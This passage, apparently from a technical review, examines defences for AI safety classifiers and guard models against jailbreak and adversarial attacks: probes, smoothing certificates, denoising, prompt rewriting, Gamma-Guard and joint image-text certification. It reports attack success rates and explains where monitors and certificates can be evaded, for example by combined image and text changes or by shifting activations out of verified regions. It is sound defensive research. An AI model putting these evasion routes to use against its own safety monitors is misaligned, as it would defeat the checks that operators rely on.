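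An attention probe takes a weighted average, with learned weights that should favour the relevant tokens. Each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its relevance score, so the relevant tokens need higher scores in longer texts to keep the same share of the weight. For 20 harmful tokens to receive half the total weight, their scores have to be 4.6 higher than the rest among 2,000 other tokens, and 10.7 higher among 900,000. Training on long prompts mostly solved this, and the attention probe then missed 1.3% of long attacks while flagging 1.2% of harmless prompts, but training became 22 times as expensive.

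Kramár and colleagues chose the 10-token window for further experiments. The method weights tokens by attention within each window, so it can ignore uninformative ones, and text outside the window cannot dilute the result.

Rules that take a maximum have a different problem with long texts, because each additional window is another chance of a false alarm. If errors in different windows were independent, a false alarm rate of 1.2% on a prompt of 900,000 tokens would require that only about one harmless window in 70 million exceed the threshold. Errors in overlapping windows are correlated, so the true figure differs, but a probe with a low error rate on short prompts may still flag a large share of long ones.

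Which rule is better depends on how heavily false alarms count against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. By that measure, the linear probe had a weighted error of 6.2% with the mean and 8.6% with the moving average, although with the mean it missed nearly every long attack. With the moving average, it flagged three quarters of a set of harmless conversations about computer security. The 10-token window had a weighted error of 2.6%.

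Some monitors don't use a window. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes that use the mean activation, attention, or the last token's activation alone. A probe on the last token does no averaging, so it depends on the language model having carried the relevant information to the end of the text.

### Training a probe with the averaging in place

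A single flag from Anthropic's monitor stops the rest of the model's answer, so one spike in its scores could block a harmless reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduce that risk with logit smoothing, which averages the scores over 16 tokens during training. When the monitor is in use, they switch to an exponential moving average, which stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

They tested different window lengths on jailbreak attempts by people Anthropic had invited to attack its systems. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The attack success rate was lowest with windows of around 16 tokens and rose for shorter and longer ones, as expected from the trade-off between stray spikes and dilution. The test excluded text beyond 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether 16 is also a good length for the very long prompts in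 the Google DeepMind experiments.

Kramár and colleagues used α = 0.5, which gives half the weight to the newest token. Their moving average therefore behaves much more like taking the highest single-token score than like using a 16-token window, which probably explains some of its false alarms. It would need α ≈ 0.12 to look back about as far as a 16-token window.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, so averaging alone doesn't show the probe which part is harmful. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can open with the same harmless sentences. If all tokens counted equally in training, the probe would learn to rate that opening as about 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token by the exponential of its averaged score, so that a token scoring 5 counts about 148 times as much as one scoring 0. The harmless opening then has little influence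 on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a lot. Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most.

The probe also adds up evidence from every layer of the model. With all layers, the attack success rate against it was about 1.4%, and it did worse with fewer. Sim and Park found that versions with a trained boundary at each layer ranked prompts more accurately than the best single layer, but a version that compared each layer's activation with the averages for safe and unsafe prompts ranked them less accurately.

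None of these results comes with a certificate, and a simple one isn't available because each activation depends on all the tokens before it. One changed word near the start can alter every score in the text, and averaging doesn't help if the whole passage scores low. If changing a token altered only that token's score, one could calculate how many tokens an attacker must change to bring every window below the threshold.

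### Checking a region instead of adding noise

Formal verification proves properties of the classifier as it is, without random copies. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the last step of a guard model, where a linear formula turns the final activation into a score. The researchers collect the activations of known harmful prompts, draw a region around them and check whether the classifier labels every point in the region unsafe.

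If the region is a box, we can check whether the score stays above the threshold throughout it by calculating the lowest score. For each coordinate, we take whichever end of the box lowers the score, then add up the results. For example, if the score is 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 4, the lowest score is −2, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4. With a threshold of zero, the box fails, even if no real prompt has an activation near that corner. The calculation takes one pass through the coordinates of a vector of any length.

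Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers for toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the regions from 10,000 toxic examples. Every configuration failed, whether it used a single box or several smaller ones.

This is less informative than it sounds, because some of the harmful examples inside the regions already scored between 0.002 and 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the thresholds. A box can't pass if the classifier misses even one point inside it, so ordinary testing would have given the same answer in those cases. A pass would also have meant little for Llama, because its single box contained only 23% of the harmful examples that the researchers had held back for checking.

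As a softer alternative, they fitted Gaussian distributions to the harmful activations and calculated the share of each distribution above a balanced threshold and above one low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts in a test set. The last column follows from the precision they report on 100 harmless prompts.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts detected, balanced threshold | Share of the distribution above it | Share above the low threshold | Harmless prompts flagged at the low threshold |
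|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |

Llama's two thresholds are the same. BERT's 100% and GPT-2's 98% offer little reassurance, because the classifiers flag most harmless prompts at those settings. The shares also match the measured detection rates poorly. BERT and GPT-2 detected almost the same number of harmful prompts, but their shares differ by 35 points. This may be partly because the calculation is exact only for the fitted Gaussian distribution, and the real activations may not be Gaussian. For Llama, the researchers had to ignore correlations between coordinates because 10,000 examples were too few to estimate them.

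A smoothing certificate covers every change to one input within a radius, through all the layers of the network, but the radius has no connection to what is harmful. Kezins and colleagues' verification method uses a region derived from harmful examples, but its proof covers only the final formula. An attacker can rewrite a prompt to move its activation out of the region, and the proof doesn't limit how easily this can be done. Harms missing from the examples have no region. Neither kind of proof can show that a classifier relies on surface cues.

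Kezins and colleagues say that smoothing requires retraining the classifier under noise, but the certificate is also valid without retraining. Their method requires neither retraining nor sampling, so it takes far less compute than smoothing to run on a large guard model.

The two approaches could in principle be combined. The angle condition for a linear probe already checks the worst point in a set, though the set is a cone of directions instead of a box. The cone comes from a smoothing bound that starts at the input. For a text classifier, however, the noise would have to be added to the token embeddings, where replacing one average word moves the input much further than any radius certified at a tolerable noise level.

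## Restoring the input before it is classified

A smoothed classifier can use only as much noise as its base classifier tolerates, and an ordinary classifier tolerates little. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a standard ImageNet classifier trained only on clean photographs. At the noise level used to certify a radius of 0.5, it labelled 12% of unattacked photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 4%. At the level used for a radius of 1.0, both figures were zero.

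An operator can train the classifier on noisy inputs, as Cohen and colleagues did, or leave it unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. Training on noise requires access to the classifier's weights, which customers who rent a classifier over the internet don't have. The second method, called denoised smoothing, doesn't require the weights, and Salman and colleagues applied it to image classifiers sold by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

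### Denoisers for images

The procedure adds Gaussian noise to each copy, passes the copy through a denoiser D and then classifies it with f, so the vote is over f(D(x + noise)). The certificate stays valid because the Gaussian proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as the base classifier. D only has to remove the random noise that the operator added, without finding the attack. Earlier image defences used denoisers to remove the attack itself, without a proof, and stronger attacks soon broke them.

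On ImageNet, a denoiser recovered much of the lost accuracy, but training the classifier on noise worked better:

| Base classifier | Certified accuracy, radius 0.5 | Smoothed accuracy at that setting | Certified accuracy, radius 1.0 | Smoothed accuracy at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 4% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Denoiser, weights unknown | 31% | 56% | 12% | 34% |
| Denoiser, weights known | 33% | 60% | 14% | 38% |
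| Classifier trained on noise | 52% | 70% | 39% | 62% |

Salman and colleagues trained a denoiser so that the classifier would give the restored picture the same label as the clean one. This "stability objective" gave better results than the obvious approach of training the denoiser to reproduce the clean picture pixel by pixel. When they didn't know the classifier's weights, they trained the denoiser with other classifiers as stand-ins.

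Their method needs a separate denoiser for each noise level. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues replaced these with a ready-made diffusion model, a type of image generator that has learned to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. The program picks the step at which the model's noise level matches σ and restores each copy in one pass. If ε is the noise that was really added, in units of σ, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it, the result is

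restored image = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

Any error in the estimate therefore remains in the picture, multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, measured this on 3,000 small photographs and found that the restored pictures moved further from the originals as σ grew. A classifier trained only on clean pictures then has to classify pictures that differ from its training data. To address this, they trained the classifier on restored pictures, using noise chosen to make the restoration as misleading as possible. This raised certified accuracy on all three image sets they tried, but it gives up the advantage of using the classifier unchanged.

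Diffusion models are also slow. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier method needed up to 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet photograph with 10,000 copies. Lei, Berner and colleagues train one network to both handle the noise and classify the picture. During training, the network sees the same picture with the same noise pattern at two slightly different strengths. It learns to give these two versions similar internal vectors and to give different pictures dissimilar ones. After further training with class labels, it classifies a noisy picture in a single pass without producing a clean one. Compared with the method of Carlini and colleagues, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 5.3% higher on average, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

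### Filling in masked words

A language model can denoise text without extra training, because guessing a missing word is close to what it already does. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) mask a random share of the words in each copy of the input and ask the model to complete the sentence fluently without changing its meaning. The same model then classifies the completed copies, and the majority label is used as the final classification.

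They tested the method with Alpaca, an open-weight language model, on two ordinary tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, and sorting news items by topic. The attack in this table, DeepWordBug, misspells words:

| Method | Reviews, unattacked | Reviews, attacked | News, unattacked | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% |
| Masking and voting | 84.0% | 52.5% | 82.0% | 58.0% |
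| Masking, filling in and voting | 90.0% | 64.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% |

Masking alone lowered accuracy on unattacked text and hardly helped against the attack. Filling in the gaps recovered most or all of that loss and raised accuracy under attack by about 12 percentage points.

The method also has a certificate of robustness to word replacement. The certificate still holds when the model fills in the masked words because, whenever the mask hides every replaced word, the model fills the gaps using the same text as it would without the attack. With up to 5% of the words replaced, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher on reviews and 26.3% higher on news than with plain masking.

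Filling in can explain only part of that gain. A majority vote can't certify a text against one replaced word unless the program masks more than half of the words, or against two unless it masks more than about 71%. But at a mask rate of 60%, the method stops filling gaps and deletes the masks instead. With so few words left, a guess can miss the original meaning, as *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, also notes. Filling in can therefore contribute to a certificate only at mask rates between 50% and 60%, and only against a single replaced word. In a 40-word news item, 5% is two words, so any certified gain there must come from deleting the masks.

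The jailbreak tests used mask rates of 5% to 30%, too low for any certificate under a majority vote. Ji and colleagues collected GCG prompts that had all worked against the chat model Vicuna-13B and counted how many the protected model refused. With 30% of the words masked, the model refused all of them if it filled the gaps first and 86% if it didn't. With SmoothLLM changing 30% of the characters, it refused only 24%, partly because a reply that the prompt made no sense didn't count as a refusal. That rule is suitable for testing a safety classifier, which has to recognise the harm.

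### Rewriting the whole prompt

SemanticSmooth uses a language model to rewrite each copy of the prompt, instead of adding the usual random noise. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, and reformatting the text. The chat model answers ten rewritten copies, and the system votes and picks an answer in the same way as SmoothLLM.

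The rewrites suit different prompts. Correcting the spelling changes most of a GCG suffix but almost nothing in a fluent jailbreak. Summarising may remove the invented story around a harmful request, but it can also remove instructions that an ordinary user cares about. The researchers therefore trained a small network to choose the kind of rewrite for each prompt. They rewarded it when the model refused a jailbreak or answered a harmless prompt correctly.

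These are the results for Vicuna-13B with GCG prompts written against the unprotected model. AlpacaEval and IFEval measure ordinary usefulness, as in the RESTA experiments:

| Defence | GCG success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.9% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swap noise | 0% | 58.7% | 18.7% |
| Spelling correction only | 14% | 81.9% | 42.9% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 63.1% | 29.1% |
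| Random choice of rewrite | 8% | 68.2% | 30.7% |
| Learned choice of rewrite | 2% | 84.4% | 44.2% |

The learned choice combines the protection of summaries with the small drawbacks of spelling correction by mostly picking summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts. The network has in effect become a jailbreak detector, and some of the result may depend on how well it recognises attacks like those in its training set. That set contained 50 prompts each from GCG, PAIR and IFEval, and the tests drew on the same three sources. The network also did well on AlpacaEval, which it hadn't seen, so familiarity with the prompts doesn't fully explain the result. The method helped less against fluent attacks.

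SemanticSmooth has no certificate, because nobody can calculate how probable a language model's paraphrases are with and without the attack. The rewriting model also receives the full attack as input, so changing one word could alter every rewrite, whereas masking that word removes its influence completely.

Paraphrasing a prompt doesn't always remove its adversarial suffix. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and sorted the results by hand. The paraphrase removed the suffix in 17 cases and turned the gibberish into a readable instruction in the other 83, such as to answer as a poem, as a software test or in a different language. One suffix that contained "mathematics" and a misspelled "laughed" became a request for a humorous approach using mathematical concepts.

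People who were shown an answer and two paraphrases made from different suffixes matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so these readings were not arbitrary. A paraphrase can thus turn a suffix attack into a fluent jailbreak. The attack usually failed anyway, perhaps because the model recognises a harmful request more easily in clean prose.

### Disrupting the prompt, then repairing it

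*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, from May 2026, combines the two approaches. The defence changes a small share of the characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites. The chat model answers the repaired copies. If at most half of the answers comply, the system returns one of the refusals. Otherwise the model answers the original prompt.

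The paper also offers a general analysis of defences that vote over altered prompts. Let α be the probability that the model refuses a single altered copy of an attack. The vote over N copies fails with probability at most ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value. The paper calls the bound tight, but it requires a much higher α than the vote needs. With ten copies and a target of 95%, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89, while the exact formula in the SmoothLLM analysis gives about 0.70. With two copies, no α satisfies the bound's condition, although 0.78 would be enough to reach the target.

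A larger problem is that the analysis doesn't limit what an attacker can do to α. The paper assumes that α grows at least in proportion to q, the share of the prompt that the program changes, and calls the growth rate a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function can change, so it can't guarantee a minimum rate of growth. That minimum has to be measured, and it may be different for the next attack. The guarantee in the paper's title is therefore weaker than a certificate, because it starts from a known refusal rate rather than a budget for the attacker.

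In the experiments, the version with a learned choice of rewrite did slightly better than SemanticSmooth on both harmful and harmless prompts:

| Defence | GCG on Vicuna | IFEval on Vicuna | GCG on Qwen2.5 | IFEval on Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 31.3% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 2.2% | 35.4% | 2.4% | 56.2% |
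| Disrupt-and-Rectify, learned choice | 0% | 36.7% | 1.0% | 58.0% |

Most of the protection seems to come from the rewriting. When the input was disrupted but not repaired, GCG still succeeded 7.2% of the time on Vicuna and 10.3% on Qwen2.5, well above its success rates against rewriting alone. In a separate test on Llama 2, answering took 0.7 seconds with one copy, 1.6 seconds with two and 7.7 seconds with ten. Even two copies reduced GCG's success rate from 49.4% to 1% or less.

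For the adaptive test, the researchers ran PAIR against each protected model, so that it could reword a request after every failure. It succeeded in 22% of attempts on Vicuna and 16% on GPT-3.5, up from 20% and 12% with PAIR prompts written against the unprotected models. GCG had no adaptive version because it needs gradients, which can't pass through the rewriting step.

Disrupt-and-Rectify's advantage on harmless prompts probably comes partly from its rule for returning an answer. Once the vote accepts a prompt, the system answers the user's own wording, whereas SemanticSmooth returns an answer to a rewrite, which may have lost some instructions. But the rule is a weakness when the repair drops both the attack and the harmful part of a request. The model will answer the harmless remainder, the vote will count that as acceptance, and the system will then answer the original prompt with the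 attack intact.

### Repair inside a guard model

The text methods above protect chat models. In *Gamma-Guard* (EMNLP 2025), Lv, Zhao and colleagues present a defence of the same name built for guard models. They compared attacked and unattacked texts inside Meta's Llama Guard and found that an attack already shifts the token embeddings. The model's leaning toward "safe" or "unsafe" stays about the same up to layer 27 of 32, then changes sharply in the last five layers. They concluded that a repair should come early, before the error spreads.

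Their repair is a small adapter after the embedding layer. It takes an embedding x, computes a correction Δ(x) with two small layers and adds it back:

new embedding = x + γ·Δ(x)

The gate γ starts at or very near zero, so the guard at first behaves exactly as before, and γ can grow during training. It can't start at exactly zero if the adapter's output layer also starts at zero, as the paper proposes. The gradient of each is multiplied by the value of the other, so both gradients would be zero and neither would ever change.

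The adapter's internal values also adjust the attention weights at every fifth layer, so that unusual tokens receive less attention. A low-pass filter removes rapid variation from the vectors in the first few layers. The additions amount to less than 0.1% of the guard's parameters and slow it by about 2%.

Only the adapters are trained, on 300 ordinary and 300 attacked examples. Training pushes the adapted guard's verdict toward the original guard's. For an attacked text, the target presumably has to be the original guard's verdict on the unattacked version, or the adapters would learn the original guard's mistakes. That would make the training very similar to the stability objective for images.

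Lv and colleagues tested two guards with twelve attacks, ranging from gibberish suffixes to replaced words and rewritten sentences, with 100 examples per attack on each of three benchmarks. Averaged over the twelve attacks, the accuracy was:

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 | With Gamma-Guard | Llama Guard 2 | With Gamma-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 5% | 95% |
| XSTest | 2% | 92% | 15% | 84% |
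| AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 1% | 78% |

With only the adapter on the embeddings, Llama Guard 3 reached 58% to 72% on the five BeaverTails attacks in this comparison. Adding the attention correction at every fifth layer raised this to 94% to 98%.

Accuracy on unattacked texts fell from 100% to 92% for Llama Guard 3 and to 94% for Llama Guard 2. The 100% partly reflects the test's design, because the researchers kept only labels on which Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and human reviewers agreed. The fall is real, but the paper doesn't divide it into missed harm and false alarms, which matter very differently to an operator. Every request in AdvBench is harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on it.

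The training examples came from the same three benchmarks and covered the same broad kinds of attack. The paper also doesn't report whether the attacks were run again on the adapted guard. If they weren't, the table measures how well the adapters undo existing attacks, and a new attack optimised against the adapters could be more effective.

Gamma-Guard differs from smoothing in that the guard reads one text once, without noise, copies or a vote, so it gets no smoothing certificate. The paper does argue that the adapter suppresses small shifts, but the argument fails. If an attack shifts the embedding by a small vector e, the new embedding shifts by

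e + γJe

where J is the matrix of Δ's derivatives. The result is much smaller than e only if γJe nearly cancels e. If γJ is small, as the paper assumes, the shift passes through almost unchanged. The adapter's middle layer has 512 coordinates, so it can fully cancel shifts in at most 512 of the embedding's 4,096 directions. It may well have learned the directions that matter for familiar attacks, but an attacker can look for others.

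### What a denoiser puts in the gaps

A denoiser can only fill in probable replacements for the words that noise removed. This works well for film reviews because reviewers usually express their opinion in several places, so the surviving words show whether the missing ones were positive or negative. Many AdvBench requests have the same redundancy. If a mask hides "insider trading" in a request for a tutorial, a phrase about not getting caught still reveals the purpose. Requests that are harmful because of one word lack this redundancy.

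A small calculation shows the limits of filling in. Take a harmful request and a harmless one that differ in a single word, and suppose the classifier is always right about a complete text. The program masks that word with probability β. When it is masked, the two requests look identical, so the denoiser inserts a harmful word with the same probability r in both. The shares of copies labelled unsafe are

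harmful request: (1 − β) + βr

harmless request: βr

The difference is 1 − β, whatever the denoiser does. A better denoiser can't recover information that the mask has destroyed. It can only move both shares up or down together:

| Mask rate β | Chance r of inserting a harmful word | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 73% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 46% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 94% | 54% |

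With 60% of the words masked, a majority vote misses the harmful request if the denoiser usually fills in something harmless, and flags the harmless request if it usually fills in something harmful. A threshold of 20%, for example, would correct the result in the second row of the table but not the third. The operator has to choose one threshold for all prompts, but r depends on the sentence around the gap.

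The very low threshold that gives text certificates their larger radii also makes it a serious problem when the denoiser inserts harmful words into a harmless request. With a threshold of 4.6×10⁻⁵ and a mask rate of 60%, the filter flags the harmless request if the denoiser fills more than about one in 13,000 gaps with a harmful word.

Rewriting a whole prompt carries similar risks, and the examples printed in the Disrupt-and-Rectify paper show each of them. In one, the program garbled a request for a script to spread misinformation on social media, and the rewrite restored it almost word for word, which would let a guard model recognise the request again. But the same rewrite turned the gibberish suffix into new instructions to update databases and manipulate settings. In another example, "one of the company's IoT devices" became "the company's devices". The lost detail was minor there,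 but a rewrite could drop the name of a reagent or a dose just as easily, and a guard that reads only the rewrite would have nothing to flag.

Training the denoiser with the stability objective should discourage such changes if the training data contain enough requests whose harm depends on a single detail. It can't help when the noise has already hidden that detail. The jailbreak tests of the rewriting methods don't measure how often this happens, because they score only the chat model's answer. One could measure it for a guard model by taking pairs of requests that differ in one decisive word, restoring many noisy copies of each, and counting how often the guard's verdict changes.

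## Smoothing a safety filter that reads text and images together

A user who can submit an image with text can alter both. Smoothing with random token changes certifies a classifier against altered text, and smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies it against an altered image, but neither certificate covers an attacker who changes both at once. Delattre and colleagues derived a certificate for that case and tested it on LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier whose input is an image, a text and a written policy on prohibited content.

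### A safe picture with a safe caption

One example is a meme with the caption "Look how many people love you". LLaVA-Guard labels the caption and the picture safe on their own, but unsafe together. The caption is friendly by itself, but a picture can turn it into mockery. A filter that checked text and images separately would let the meme through. The policy therefore requires LLaVA-Guard to judge the text, the image and their combined meaning. It also requires the answer "safe" if the intent is ambiguous.

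The researchers collected 400 such pairs from Hateful Memes, a public set of memes for research on hate speech. They discarded captions that LLaVA-Guard flagged without the picture, erased the writing from the remaining pictures with an image-editing model, and kept a pair only if the guard passed the bare picture and flagged the combination. Because LLaVA-Guard's own verdicts serve as the correct answers, the test can show whether noise or an attack changes a verdict, but not whether the original verdict was right.

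Pairs like these are uncommon in broader collections. In MM-SafetyBench, a general test set for models that read images, 7.5% of 1,680 samples met the same conditions.

### Why two certificates don't make one

Delattre and colleagues explain that a certificate for either the image or the text holds only while the other stays fixed. If an attacker changes the text before changing the image, the image certificate no longer applies, because it was calculated for the original text.

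A small example shows the gap. Suppose a filter masks each token with probability 0.5, adds Gaussian noise to the image, and flags a pair if more than 40% of the noisy copies look unsafe. For one harmful pair, that share is 95%. These are the lowest shares that an attacker could cause:

| Attack | Lowest possible unsafe share | Still flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| One token replaced | 45% | Yes |
| Image changed by half of σ | 87% | Yes |
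| Both | 39% | Not guaranteed |

Each change is within its own certified budget, but the two together can get the pair past the filter.

A simple way to combine the two calculations is to use the lowest share after the image change, 87%, as the starting share for the token calculation, which gives 37%. This guarantee is valid provided that both calculations use the same joint noise, though it is slightly weaker than the exact 39%. The loss can be much larger at the settings Delattre and colleagues used. If the guard flags 99% of the copies at a corruption rate of 0.25, and the attacker may replace three tokens, this shortcut certifies an image change of only 0.17σ, while the exact calculation certifies 2.4σ. Using the shortcut with the token change first gives 1.4σ.

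### The joint calculation

The exact calculation again ranks noisy copies by their likelihood ratio to find the worst classifier that fits the observed vote. With text alone, many copies tie. Adding image noise removes practically all ties, because the ratio of a text-image pair is the text ratio multiplied by the image ratio, and the image ratio varies continuously.

There is then exactly one cut-off t at which the copies with a ratio below t make up the observed unsafe share p. For an image change of length ε, t solves

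p = Σ P(z) · Φ( ε/2σ + (σ/ε)·(ln t − ln γ(z)) )

where the sum runs over all possible noisy texts z, P(z) is the probability of z under the original text, and γ(z) is its likelihood ratio. The right-hand side rises steadily with t, so a program can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. The program makes 10,000 noisy copies of the pair. In each one, it adds Gaussian noise to the image, restores the image with a denoiser, and replaces some text tokens with random ones. LLaVA-Guard labels every copy.
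2. From the count of "unsafe" labels, the program calculates a lower bound on p with 99% confidence.
3. It finds the worst token change within the budget. With this kind of noise, only the number of changed tokens matters, so one calculation covers every possible choice of words.
4. It solves the equation for t.
5. It calculates how often copies of the attacked pair would fall below t. If that share is still above the decision threshold τ, the certificate covers the attack.

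By repeating the last three steps for larger changes, the program finds the largest image radius for each token budget.

With masked tokens the answer has a simple form. If the attacker changes d tokens, the lowest possible unsafe share is

β^d · Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ), where q = (p − (1 − β^d)) / β^d

As with text alone, only the copies in which the mask hides the whole text attack still count in the worst case. These make up a share β^d of all copies. For the guard to have flagged a share p of all copies, it must have flagged at least a share q of these. The image attack then reduces q in the same way as it reduces an ordinary vote. If q is zero or less, there is no guarantee.

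The calculation gives the ordinary Gaussian certificate if the attacker leaves the text alone, and it approaches the ordinary text certificate as the image change shrinks to zero. Delattre and colleagues also applied it outside safety filtering, to census records that mix numbers with categories. Allowing two changed categories reduced the largest certified change in the numbers from at least 1.9 to 0.75.

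### What the certificates cover

The main test assumes that the attacker appends a suffix to the caption and alters the image. The program makes room for the suffix with padding and adds token noise only there, so the caption itself stays intact. These are the average budgets at β = 0.25:

| Noise | Image radius | Suffix tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

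Protecting against joint attacks therefore reduces either budget by only about 6%. But the two figures in the last row apply to different attacks. The image radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker may add only one token. In another test with the same β, the average image radius at each pair's largest token budget was 3.21.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 3.76 allows a change of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255 in every value of a 224 × 224 colour image. The attacks on LLaVA-1.5 described earlier could change each value by 16 levels.

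Delattre and colleagues also calculated the averages from only 100 of the 400 pairs, those for which at least one method gave a non-trivial certificate. If the other 300 counted as zero, the averages for joint noise would fall to 0.94 and 0.77 tokens. For their timing test, they report averages of 2.07 and 1.48 for the same method but don't say which pairs they used, so the typical budget is uncertain. On the suitable samples from MM-SafetyBench, the averages were 3.37 and 3.62 tokens.

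Certified accuracy at an image radius of 0.5 and three suffix tokens was 38% with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1.0. With five or more tokens, almost no pair had a certificate, even for tiny image changes. The settings largely determine this limit, however good the guard is. Under the masking formula, the guard must flag 98.4% of the copies to certify three tokens at β = 0.25. For five tokens, it can label at most two of the 10,000 copies "safe", and six tokens cannot be certified even if it flags every copy.

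Delattre and colleagues chose random replacement because the bound for masking worsens quickly as the suffix grows. With a realistic vocabulary, the bound for replacement has nearly the same problem. Chen and colleagues compared masking and replacement at equal vote shares and certified the same number of tokens with both in eleven of twelve cases.

A higher corruption rate allows longer suffixes but certifies fewer pairs:

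| β | Pairs with a certificate | Average token budget | Average image radius at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 | 4.99 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 8.00 | 4.57 |

The unrounded percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so this test can't have used exactly 100 or 400 pairs. It could have used 85, for example.

At β = 1.0 the program replaces every suffix token, so the attacker's choice of words hardly matters. The average of 8.00 is the largest budget the researchers considered. At this setting, a pair needs only a few unsafe votes to get a certificate. If the table is right, LLaVA-Guard almost never flagged the other 59% of pairs once random tokens followed the caption.

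Adding noise only to the suffix is difficult in practice because a filter receives the caption and the suffix as one text, with nothing to mark where the attack begins. If the filter treats all of it as the caption and adds noise only after it, the whole attack remains in every copy. Chen and colleagues avoided this by adding noise to everything after a fixed prefix of ten tokens. The certificates for LLaVA-Guard would suit a system in which the operator knows where the legitimate text ends, for example because a template fixes its length.

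Adding noise to the whole text doesn't require that knowledge, but it lowers the average budget to 0.33 tokens with joint noise and 1.02 with text noise alone. An average of 0.33 means that at least two thirds of the pairs have no certificate against even one changed token, probably because one word can often change the meaning of a meme.

### Four unsafe votes in 10,000

Delattre and colleagues took their threshold of 4.6×10⁻⁵ from Chen and colleagues. It equals the 99% upper bound on the unsafe share when none of 100,000 copies gets an "unsafe" label, so it may have been derived that way.

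Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative and argue that certification requires a guard that is highly confident about the original pair. This is true of the text budget, since certifying against even one suffix token requires an unsafe share above 75% at β = 0.25, but not of the image budget. If the guard flags only four of 10,000 copies, the 99% lower bound on the unsafe share is 8.2×10⁻⁵, which is above the threshold, so the pair is certified unsafe with an image radius of 0.14σ. If it flags three, the bound is 4.4×10⁻⁵ and the pair gets no certificate.

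The threshold also accounts for much of the reported image radius. Of the two noise levels in the suffix experiments, only σ = 1.0 can produce an average of 3.99, because 10,000 unanimous copies at σ = 0.5 give at most 3.61. At σ = 1.0, a pair with an unsafe share of 53% gets a radius of 3.99, but it would get only 0.08 under a majority vote. The published averages don't show whether most pairs had moderate unsafe shares like this one or whether some had shares near 100% and others near zero.

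According to Delattre and colleagues, the results are qualitatively stable because changing the threshold can only move the radius in one direction, but this doesn't limit how far the radius moves. In Chen and colleagues' text experiments with β = 0.1, raising the threshold to 0.001 reduced the average radius from 1.64 to 1.15 tokens, and raising it to 0.01 reduced the radius to 0.89.

The study also compares the method with MMCert, an earlier defence that classifies random subsets of a text's tokens and an image's patches. When MMCert kept half the tokens and half the patches, the average unsafe share over 100 pairs was 12%, yet the paper reports that no pair exceeded the certification threshold. This is impossible with a threshold of 4.6×10⁻⁵, because at least twelve pairs would have to exceed it for the average to reach 12%. The comparison must have used a much higher threshold for MMCert,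 so it doesn't show which method certifies more.

Whether such a low threshold is usable depends on how often it flags harmless pairs. Delattre and colleagues give no false alarm rate, and all 400 of their test pairs are unsafe. They checked that Gaussian noise alone doesn't produce "unsafe" labels, but they report no numbers for this and didn't check the random tokens.

Those tokens could cause many false alarms. If the padding has room for four tokens and β is 0.25, each copy contains one random token on average. Chen and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in their calculations. With a vocabulary of that size, three words that make a harmless meme look hateful would be enough to push its unsafe share above the threshold, and there could easily be three slurs that do this.

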